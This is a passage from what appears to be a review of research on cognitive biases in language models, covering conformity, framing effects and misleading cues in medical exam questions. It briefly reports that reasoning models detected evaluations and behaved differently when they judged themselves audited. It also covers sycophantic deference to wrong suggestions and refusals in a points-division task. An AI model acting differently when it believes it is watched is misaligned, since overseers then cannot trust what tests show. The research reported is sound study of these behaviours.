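Jhang also tested newly written conjunction problems. One describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who lists every bird species he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, and separately the probability that he drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting, the conjunction was lower than the single event on average, as it should be. When Jhang asked for the related probabilities in a single prompt, the conjunction fell by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to the single event in four model settings. Presenting the statements together may have prompted the models to make their estimates consistent. Because these results are averages, they don't show how often individual answers broke the rule.

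### Naming the experiment

Jiang and colleagues also told models that a question was a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy, and accuracy rose. Bose found that naming the test could lower accuracy in the Asch experiment.

In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines is as long as a reference line. The answer is obvious, but several other people secretly working with the experimenter first give the same wrong answer. About a third of participants go along with them. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write a wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model responds.

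This is one of the experiments in PsyAgentBench, which varies three features of the prompt:

- **Label:** A named prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. A blind prompt presents the same thing as a routine task.
- **Content:** The task uses either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. For Asch, the invented version has strings of symbols instead of lines.
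- **Persona:** The prompt describes the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement, or doesn't describe it at all.

This makes 12 combinations for each experiment. Bose ran each combination with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items per seed. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which didn't work as intended. The table shows how often three models with publicly available weights gave the group's wrong answer in the Asch experiment.

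| Model | Content | Blind, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

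The models almost never conformed without the label. When they had no persona, adding the label made no real difference to the Llama models but raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from 0% to 83.3%, far above Bose's human baseline of 37%. In its written answers, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct length and then wrote that it was following the group.

The same pressure had no effect in the blind condition, so gpt-oss-120B doesn't seem to give in to social pressure in general. It may have been acting out a result described in its training data, or it may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. In either case, its answer could be a reasonable response to a request to play a participant. Thorstad's surrogate account doesn't support calling this a bias either. Asch's participants didn't know the purpose of the experiment, and a person who did would have little reason to follow the group.

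Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time when Bose combined the label with the agreeable persona, but only 3.8% of the time when symbols replaced the lines. This suggests that it was recalling Asch's experiment in particular. gpt-oss-120B still conformed 85.8% of the time with the symbols, so it may have learned more generally how people behave in such studies. The comparison isn't exact, because the symbol task was harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% wrong even without a group. The persona may also have acted as a direct instruction to agree with the group, since it describes a model that values group harmony.

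### Sunk costs and refusals

Bose ran the other experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. Naming the experiment in the prompt hardly affected anchoring, but the model showed a human-like framing effect only when the prompt included the name.

Naming the experiment never produced a sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of past spending. Mentioning earlier spending made no difference to the model's choices in nine of the 12 combinations and at most 1.9 percentage points' difference in the others, compared with about 35 points in humans. The model presumably knew about this famous effect too, so knowing the usual human result isn't always enough to make a model reproduce it.

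But the question may have been too easy to reveal a sunk cost effect, because the scenarios said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. In Imperatrice and colleagues' 2,000 sunk cost trials, Jev always rejected the investment, but mentioning earlier spending still raised the probability it gave to investing. The probability rose from 1% to 6% or 7% in the original scenario, depending on the order of the options, and from 0% to just over 9% in an edited scenario. A shift of that size could change the choice if the options were more evenly matched.

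Refusals caused a different problem in the minimal group experiment, where a participant divides points between two groups formed on a trivial basis. People tend to favour their own group. The textbook version sorts participants by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and Bose's invented version sorts them by a coin flip. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 14.4% of blind trials and 23.8% of named trials in the painter version. In the coin-flip version, it refused in 19.4% of blind trials and 10.0% of named trials. With either persona, it refused in at most 4.4% of trials in any condition.

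Bose could measure favouritism only in the trials that the model didn't refuse. The measure runs from −1, when all the points go to the other group, to 1, when they all go to the model's own group. In the named trials with the painters and no persona, it averaged a little over 0.2. The 23.8% of trials that the model refused could have fallen anywhere on the scale, so the average for all trials might have been anything from just below 0 to about 0.4. That range includes both 0, which means no favouritism, and the human baseline of 0.35. Bose nearly missed the refusals because they contained curly apostrophes that the software didn't recognise, so it counted them as badly formatted answers.

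Two other experiments failed for different reasons. One tested whether people return favours, but the agreeable persona granted every request and the disagreeable one granted almost none, with or without a favour. The other tested whether people overestimate how many others share their opinions. The "others" were repeated answers from the same model, which were far more alike than answers from a group of people would be.

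### What the label does

Each result is based on 120 to 160 answers, but Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario in each experiment, so other scenarios might give different results.

There was also no test that named the wrong experiment. An experimenter could tell gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in an anchoring study and then give it the Asch task. If it still conformed about 83% of the time, mentioning any psychology experiment would seem to be enough to make it act like a human subject. If it didn't, the effect would have to depend on the words "Asch conformity".

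A model given a blind prompt may still recognise the test. Bose cites research in which reasoning models detected evaluations and changed their behaviour, refusing more when they classified the situation as an audit and complying more when they classified it as hypothetical. Even without a label, gpt-oss-120B may have recognised the Asch experiment and given the right answer for that reason. Invented symbols make this less likely, but a group that unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer is still a strong clue. A better-disguised test would apply the same pressure during ordinary work, for example by asking the model to check an invoice total after five reviewers had approved the wrong figure.

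## Gain and loss framing: the bias conceded as real

The bias that Thorstad conceded as real in 2024 also comes from a famous experiment. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
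|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be |
| "Die" | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two versions describe the same programmes. But 28% of people chose the risky programme in the "saved" version and 78% chose it in the "die" version. If everyone has a settled answer to each version, at least half would switch from the sure programme to the risky one when the wording changed.

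The risky programme saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same as the sure one, and a reasonable person could prefer either. The alleged error is inconsistency, since a preference between two programmes shouldn't depend on how someone describes them. Switching doesn't change the average number of lives saved here. But if the risky programme had a 40% chance of saving everyone, it would save 240 people on average. Someone who wanted to save as many people as possible, but chose the sure programme whenever the description mentioned survivors, would then save 40 fewer people on average. Whoever wrote the description could also steer the decision.

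### The evidence behind the concession

Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 versions of the disease problem with various probabilities. On average it took the risky option 45% of the time in the "saved" version and 74% of the time in the "die" version. The rate also varied widely with the probabilities, from 11% to 84% in the results they tabulate for the "saved" version.

Thorstad's concession was based on a different study, Talboy and Fuller's *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023). It tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard for five biases in March 2023, then tested both again in August along with GPT-4. In four of the five framing tests, the model switched programmes between the positive and negative versions. Only Bard in August chose the same programme in both.

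Thorstad wrote that this was good evidence of a framing effect and that the effect was undesirable. He called it a bias because the programmes stay the same, so it looks irrational to favour a different one when only the description changes.

The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence was weak. Talboy and Fuller report a single choice for each version in each test. A model that chose at random would switch half the time, and five such models would produce at least four switches about 19% of the time. The disease problem is also so well known that the usual result was probably in the models' training data. And the prompt began with the instruction to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials", so a model that gave the typical human answer was arguably following instructions.

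Thorstad's later manuscript, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, leaves framing among the biases still to be assessed. For framing, it cites Binz and Schulz, and Jones and Steinhardt, instead of Talboy and Fuller. It neither repeats nor withdraws the concession.

### Can a frame change the question?

The two versions are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people take it to mean at least 200, just as someone who says they have $20 for a taxi may well have $25. By the same logic, "400 people will die" means at least 400.

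Suppose a reader of the "saved" version thinks there is a one in four chance that another 100 people will survive. The sure programme then saves 225 people on average, and the risky one saves 200. If a reader of the "die" version thinks there is a one in four chance that another 100 will die, the sure programme saves only 175 on average. The first reader should therefore choose the sure programme and the second the risky one, as people usually do, and neither has made a mistake. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly", though other researchers have found that it survives.

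Logically equivalent sentences can carry different information, because the speaker chose between them. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can infer that it was probably full before. A surgeon who mentions a 10% death rate instead of a 90% survival rate may be hinting that the operation is unusually dangerous.

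The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020). He argues that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions, because each description brings out different reasons. In one of his examples, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. He would be both killing his child and obeying a goddess, and he has to take both descriptions seriously. Thorstad's manuscript cites Bermúdez among the writers who challenge the standards behind alleged biases, so Thorstad may now see more room for a defence of framing than he did in 2024.

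These defences work only for some cases. Bermúdez's argument fits a tragic dilemma much better than it fits the wordings "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of no success", which don't point to different values. An experimenter can rule out Mandel's reading by giving exact numbers for the survivors and the dead in each version and changing only which comes first. They can rule out hints from the speaker by explaining in the prompt that the wording was random or by telling the model to ignore it.

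It also helps to include enough information to determine the right answer. An invented example:

- "A computer decides at random whether to report the chance of success or the chance of failure. For this investment, it reports a chance of failure of exactly 40%. The investment costs $8,000, and pays back $16,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. I want to maximise my expected wealth. Should I invest?"

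The expected payment is 0.6 × $16,000 = $9,600, so the correct answer is yes. If the model answers yes when the computer reports a 60% chance of success but no when it reports a 40% chance of failure, we know that the model is biased and that the failure wording produced the mistake.

### Advice on high-stakes decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) meets some of these conditions. It introduced FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a test of framing in advice, in October 2026. The researchers had GPT-5 draft 288 decisions, then selected and refined 240 of them, with 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer matters. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup.

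Each decision was presented with four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. At 60%, the gain wording for the startup includes "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome". The loss wording includes a 40% chance that it will not, and a neutral wording states the estimated probability of a positive outcome. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

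The researchers tested seven models and got valid answers to all three wordings in 6,644 cases. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of them, or 32.4%. Only 42 cases, or 0.63%, were direct reversals between yes and no.

In 1,301 cases, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain wording and "no" to the loss wording. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain wording and "uncertain" to the loss wording. Only 129 of the changes to or from "uncertain" went the other way. At least 92% of all the changes therefore made the advice more discouraging when the prompt mentioned the bad outcome, which makes this a bias and not just unreliability.

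| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably. The other six models changed their recommendations about 27% of the time. All seven are older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Jhang tested for anchoring.

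The wording also affected the models' explanations. Three people read 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They judged that the answers to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 out of 5, against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). The raters agreed only moderately.

A model may also change its recommendation at random. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and sent each prompt three times to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Random variation can therefore explain only a small part of the effect.

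But repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the answers would vary with an ordinary rewording. The neutral wording could help measure that, because it names the good outcome, as the gain wording does. If the models' recommendations also changed a lot between the neutral and gain wordings, some of the difference between gain and loss would be general prompt sensitivity. The loss wording also contains the word "not" and a different number, either of which could have affected the answers. A version with "a 40% chance of failure" would at least remove the negation.

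We also can't tell which of the two answers was worse. The average rise in the risk rating was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. For someone about to put 40% of their savings into a startup with a 20% chance of success, a firm no may be better advice than "uncertain", so the gain wording may be the misleading one. The scenarios mostly don't specify what the user wants or how much they stand to gain or lose, so the test measures the consistency of the advice, not its quality.

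### Standardising the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the effect. In one, they replaced the gain or loss sentence with a standard sentence that gives both probabilities. In the other, they added an instruction to work out both probabilities and not to base the recommendation on whether the wording is positive or negative.

| Condition | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating with loss wording |
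|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 36.8% | 0.36 |
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Conversational, with instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Standard sentence | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The fall from 34.2% to 6.7% follows from the design, because the gain and loss sentences both become the same sentence and the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is the ordinary variation between repeated answers, which Zhang and colleagues had already measured at 7.1%.

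The method could still be useful. A medical chatbot, for example, could rewrite the user's probabilities before answering, so that two patients with the same odds got the same advice. This would remove the difference in wording from the model's input, but the model would remain as sensitive to wording as before. The standard sentence is also a frame, because it always gives the good outcome first. Putting the bad outcome first might lead to different advice.

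Instructing the model to ignore the positive or negative wording gives a better test of whether the bias is an error. In the original test, a model could reasonably infer that a user who wrote about the chance of failure was worried, and advise more caution. The instruction removes that justification, yet the recommendation still changed 22.8% of the time, and the risk rating was 0.15 points higher with the loss wording (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.21). We would call it a mistake if a human adviser kept leaning in one direction after the same request, so Thorstad's surrogate account supports calling it a mistake in a model.

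### The disease problem without its name

In PsyAgentBench, Bose used the disease problem and an invented version about logistics failures, and varied whether the prompt named the experiment. The score is the share of sure choices under the gain framing minus the share under the loss framing, and Bose puts the human score at about 0.50. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's scores.

| Scenario | Persona | Blind | Named |
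|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | None | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Disease | Sceptical | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| Invented | None | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Invented | Sceptical | −0.14 | −0.46 |

Without a persona, the model showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. In the named disease problem, it chose the sure programme 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% in the loss version. The effect was larger in the invented logistics scenario, so the model wasn't just repeating the percentages from the original study. It may have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to switch their choice between versions. But Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so something else about the logistics scenario could explain the larger effect.

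The blind result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model chose the sure option almost every time in both versions. Even a considerable shift in its preference might not have changed its choices. The sceptical persona partly addresses this problem. In the blind condition, it reduced the share of sure choices to around 50%, where a framing effect would be easier to see. The score was still close to zero for the disease problem, and for the invented scenario it leaned slightly in the opposite direction to the human effect. However, the persona may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

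These results suggest that Talboy and Fuller's models may have been acting out a well-known experiment. That explanation fits the results of FRAMEBENCH-HPS less easily, because its prompts look like ordinary requests for advice and don't mention any experiment.

### Are the prompts really equivalent?

Wang and Zhang (March 2026) reported a far larger effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They described a vote in which everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. They gave each of 82 models, from 11 families, two versions of the prompt and asked 20 times per version which option it would choose if it were a living person. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one version and 68.8% with the other.

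Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but they differ in several ways:

- Only the first version promises that "If you choose option A, you will survive".
- Only the second version says that everyone will survive if more than half choose B.
- The first version says that every living human must vote, while the second doesn't say who is voting.
- The second version doesn't say what happens if the vote is split exactly in half.

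A careful reader could infer most of what is missing. For example, in the second version B voters die if A wins, which suggests that A voters survive. But this isn't stated, so choosing B is easier to defend there than in the first version.

Even if the rules were identical, a sentence that draws attention to B could change the reasons for choosing it. The best choice depends on what other people will do, and a voter may reasonably expect them to have read the same prompt. If only 4.3% of people vote for B, those voters all die. If 68.8% do, everyone survives, and a voter who wants to protect other people has a good reason to join them. In the disease problem, the best choice doesn't depend on what other people choose.

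The choices of the models that showed their reasoning changed much less between the two versions. These models chose B in 0.3% of trials with the first version and 25.4% with the second, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% for the other models. Reasoning could explain the smaller change, but so could other differences between the models.

A proposal and its negation make a neater pair of prompts. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has a chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which was that he should rob the store in one prompt and that he should not in another.

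Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By this measure, support among four small open-weight models rose from 24% to 77% when "not" was added, because the models disagreed with the statement about three quarters of the time whether it said "should" or "should not". Elkins and Chun point out that rejecting both versions can be consistent, since an action may be permissible without being required. They don't think this explains their results, though, because people who read 198 of the answers found only one that described the action that way.

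A misunderstanding of the answer format seems more likely. When asked whether the repairman should not rob the store, commercial models from US companies appeared to support the robbery 98% of the time. That level of support is implausible, and the models may have answered "disagree" to oppose the robbery. The human readers found that 39 of 102 answers counted as support didn't support the action, and that 25 of those gave reasons against it.

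When "not" was added, average support across the 16 models rose from about 28% to 42% in the forced answers but fell from 34% to 26% in the human coding. The human-coded figures are estimates from a small sample, but they suggest that much of the apparent instability came from making the models choose between "agree" and "disagree".

### Questions with a right answer

Arithmetic avoids most of these difficulties because the wording can't change the correct answer. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare two people's totals, such as the hours each spends cleaning. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts included one of those comparative terms as a cue, either in a question or in a remark about what one of the people often does, while others had no such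 cue.

For each possible answer, the researchers calculated a directional error rate:

directional error = number of times the model wrongly gave that answer ÷ number of problems where that answer was wrong

Suppose "equal" is the wrong answer to 200 problems, and a model answers "equal" to 20 of them with a neutral prompt and 120 with a prompt that mentions equality. Its directional error rises from 10% to 60%. In the six models Shafiei and colleagues tested in May 2025, mentioning equality raised this error from almost nothing to as much as 94%. The larger models were generally less affected. When the models reasoned step by step in free text, most directional errors fell below 30%.

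Some of these errors may come from confusion about who is being compared with whom. When the prompt ended with a remark containing "less", Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" 58% of the time, compared with only 25% when the remark contained "more", which is the opposite of following the cue. The researchers found that models required to put their reasoning and answer in a fixed format often did the sum correctly but then described the first person's total instead of the second's. Those answers are still wrong, but the error isn't in weighing the quantities.

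*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 on choices presented as pure mathematics. Both models had shown framing effects when the choices were described in ordinary language. When they had to calculate the expected values, both said the options were equal every time, for both gains and losses. The models could evidently do the calculation. But the mathematical version also left out the people, the consequences and any hints from the speaker, so we can't tell which of these had caused the earlier effects.

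### Does the concession stand?

FRAMEBENCH-HPS and PsyAgentBench measure different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Bose tested whether a model switches between a sure outcome and a gamble, which psychologists call risky-choice framing. Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to attribute framing, where the description of a single option affects how good it seems. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled 75% lean than when it is labelled 25% fat. A model could show one effect without the other.

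The results would differ even if the effect were equally strong in both tests. Suppose a model advises against anything it rates as riskier than 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, and that mentioning failure adds 0.3 to its rating. Its advice will change on a decision it would otherwise rate 3.8, but not on one it would rate 2.5. FRAMEBENCH-HPS has hundreds of decisions, many of them close calls, and allows the model to answer that it is uncertain. Bose's blind prompts used two scenarios in which the model strongly preferred one option, so a small shift could easily have gone unnoticed. The direction of the effect also varies between tests, and Kraishan's large test battery, discussed in a later section, produced a reversed framing score.

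Thorstad was right to concede that framing affects models, but the study he relied on provided little evidence for it. The best evidence now is that several models gave more discouraging advice when a prompt mentioned failure, and that three of them still did so when told to ignore the wording. This bias is smaller than the one in the disease problem. It mostly moves advice by one step, from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. There is little evidence that models switch between safe and risky options as people do unless the prompt encourages them to act like human subjects.

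Even a one-step change can matter, because a patient who hears "no" may turn down a treatment they would have discussed further with their doctor if the answer had been "uncertain". Patients would normally ask only once, so they have no way of knowing that the advice depended on the wording.

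## Misleading suggestions in medical exam questions

In many of the framing tests, neither of a model's two answers was clearly worse. Medical exam questions have an official answer, so researchers can add a misleading suggestion, such as a colleague's opinion, and count how many of the model's right answers become wrong.

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, did this with 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Here is one of them in shortened form:

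- **Control:** A man of 67 has had arthritis for 16 years. His right knee is swollen and painful, and his nails are pitted. Is the most likely diagnosis psoriatic arthritis, arthritis mutilans, rheumatoid arthritis, familial Mediterranean fever or mixed connective tissue disease?
- **Treatment:** The same question, followed by a sentence telling the model that it believes most of its colleagues favour arthritis mutilans.

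Pitted nails are a typical sign of psoriatic arthritis, so the colleagues are wrong.

### What the added sentences told the models

Schmidgall and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of seven biases that affect doctors. In the table, X stands for a wrong answer.

| Name of the bias | What the sentence told the model |
|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis | The patient is convinced that medical sources point to X |
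| Recency | You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X |
| Confirmation | You were confident earlier that the answer was X |
| Frequency | Doctors most often diagnose such cases as X |
| Cultural | People from the patient's culture often treat X with herbal remedies |
| Status quo | Your hospital has used X for ten years |
| False consensus | You believe most of your colleagues think the answer is X |

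All six models were less accurate with the added sentences. GPT-4 got 72.7% of the plain questions right and lost about 5 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 got 49.7% right and lost 17.8 points on average, falling to 23.9% with the false consensus sentence. *HALF* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the same test, reports results for newer models. OpenAI's o4-mini got 92.5% of the plain questions right and lost only 1.9 points on average, but DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points with the frequency sentence and 20 with the false consensus one.

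The loss of accuracy therefore holds up across many questions and models. But each bias was tested with only one sentence, which is little evidence about, for example, recency bias in general.

A bigger problem is that some of the bias names don't fit the sentences they label. False consensus bias is a tendency to overestimate how many people share your opinion, but the model had not yet given an opinion, and the sentence only described what its colleagues thought. The frequency sentence supplies a base rate, which a good doctor should take into account. Most of the sentences report somebody's judgment, so a model that treats the text it is given as reliable would lose accuracy on this test without having any of the seven biases.

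Schmidgall and colleagues also showed the models two solved examples, one that wrongly followed the suggestion and one that correctly rejected it. GPT-4 then averaged 75.2% on the questions with misleading suggestions, higher than its score on the plain questions. The examples may have helped it with exam questions in general. But the suggestion was wrong in both examples, so GPT-4 may also have learned to rule out whatever answer the prompt suggested. That habit would raise its score on this test but would do harm in a hospital, where colleagues' suggestions are often right.

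### Radiology questions with and without images

Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto found much larger losses in a 2026 study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, which the Radiological Society of North America describes in *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. The team tested ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 400 questions in the style of radiology board exams. Each question had four possible answers, and half of the questions included images.

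The team added three kinds of cue. Authority cues were confident, expert-sounding statements; complexity cues suggested that the more sophisticated answer was better; and anchoring cues were prominent but misleading facts. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Cue | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
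| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Accuracy on the image questions fell below 25%, the score for random guessing. Distraction alone should not have lowered it that far, so the cues must have steered the models away from the right answers. Assuming the models followed the authority cue on some questions and otherwise did as well as before, they followed it on about 25% of the text questions and 75% of the image questions.

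*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) reports similar steering in simulated consultations with patients who had wrongly diagnosed themselves. Across six older models, between 46.7% and 81.0% of errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33.3% expected if errors were spread randomly among the wrong answers. A better baseline would be how often the models made the same error when the patient had not suggested it, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

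Dietrich's team also told the models to identify and disregard misleading cues. This raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the text questions and 15.8 on the image questions, but not to its original level. Given this instruction, the models had much less reason to presume the prompt was honest, so at least some of the remaining loss looks like a real failure. Showing the models an example of a cue that led to a wrong answer raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the text questions and 24.9 on the image questions.

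Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who wrote a commentary on the study, told RSNA that the prompts are "not exotic adversarial tricks; they are recognizably human". He argued that tests of medical models should measure both their knowledge and how easily they can be misled. Radiologists do build assumptions into their questions, but those assumptions are often right. The study measured only the harm from wrong suggestions, as did Jones and Steinhardt's test of misleading code.

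### When should a model follow a colleague?

Suppose a question has five possible answers. A model is right 70% of the time on questions like this one, and a colleague is right 90% of the time. The model favours A and the colleague says B. Assume that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, and that all five answers were equally likely at the start. There are then three possibilities:

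- **A is correct:** the chance of the model choosing A and the colleague choosing B is 0.7 × (0.1 ÷ 4) = 0.0175.
- **B is correct:** the chance is (0.3 ÷ 4) × 0.9 = 0.0675.
- **Another answer is correct:** the chance is 3 × (0.3 ÷ 4) × (0.1 ÷ 4) = 0.0056.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the colleague is right is 0.0675 ÷ 0.0906, or 74%. The model should switch to B, although this will sometimes mean giving up a correct answer. More generally, it should switch whenever the colleague's answer is more likely to be right than its own.

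| Model's chance of being right | Colleague's accuracy | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 19% | 74% |
| 70% | 50% | 57% | 24% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 31% |

The last row shows why confidence matters. A model that is right 70% of the time overall may be 95% certain of a particular answer, and should then keep it. If the colleague tends to be drawn to the same wrong answers as the model, their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

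*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the same standard for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. By this standard, agreeing about a matter of fact is a failure only when the model moves further towards the user's belief than the evidence justifies. This is difficult to judge because the reliability of the user and the model is usually unknown.

A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five models 200 cases in Turkish. The models were right 58.8% of the time without a cue but rated their confidence at 89.6% on average. Accuracy fell to 47.8% when the prompt stated that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and to 35.5% when it attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist.

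If the models had been 90% likely to be right, they should have followed only a specialist who was even more reliable. Given their actual accuracy, it made sense to follow a specialist who was right more than about 59% of the time. Thorstad's surrogate account gives this defence some support, since we wouldn't call a junior dentist biased for deferring to a specialist on a hard case. Geduk and colleagues didn't test correct suggestions either.

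### Controls for trust and distraction

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) ran the missing controls on 5,000 general exam questions in English and four Indian languages. They required four models to answer with a single letter, without extended reasoning. They picked one wrong answer to each question and attributed it to different sources.

The first control added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, "This question was selected from an evaluation set", to check whether extra text alone would disrupt the models. Accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as without the sentence. It fell to 30.0% when the prompt presented an incorrect answer as an expert's choice, so the length of the prompt can't explain the loss. This control doesn't rule out that merely mentioning an answer lowers accuracy, because the irrelevant sentence doesn't name one.

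They then had the expert choose the right answer, which raised accuracy to 84.9%. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, a correct expert opinion added 35.0 points and a wrong one cost 19.9. If p is the share of expert opinions that are right, the average change in accuracy is:

35.0 × p − 19.9 × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 36%, so the models' trust in experts would help them wherever experts are right more often than that. That figure may be too low for real experts, because Ravikiran and Vohra picked the wrong answers at random, and an expert's mistakes are probably more plausible. The figure also doesn't show that the models trusted experts the right amount.

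The most useful control stated how reliable the source was. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy without a cue | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.2% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

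Gemma's behavior roughly matched the Bayesian calculation. It often followed the reliable source but almost never followed the unreliable one, so seeing an answer mentioned had little effect by itself. Qwen gave up more than a quarter of its correct answers however unreliable the source was. Trust in testimony can't justify this, because a reasonable reader would trust a source that is usually right more than one that is usually wrong.

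GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the source's reliability either, but it mostly kept its correct answers. This may not be the best result in the table, because a model that is right less than half of the time should often defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, unless it has good reason to be confident about the particular question. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure the models' confidence, and they don't claim to have shown that deferring was irrational. They found that models switched more often on questions that the other models got wrong, as we would expect if the models were less certain of those answers.

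*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) compared the effects of right and wrong suggestions on medical exam questions. A small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of the questions correctly without a suggestion. A board-certified physician's opinion raised that by 38.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when it was wrong. By the same calculation as before, the physician's opinions improve the model's overall accuracy if they are right more than about 48% of the time.

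The model's response to a first-year medical student is harder to defend. The student's wrong opinions lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 points, but according to Mammen and colleagues' table, correct opinions lowered it by 12.7. Unless first-year students do worse than chance, the model shouldn't treat their support for an answer as evidence against it.

### Trusting a source and agreeing with the user

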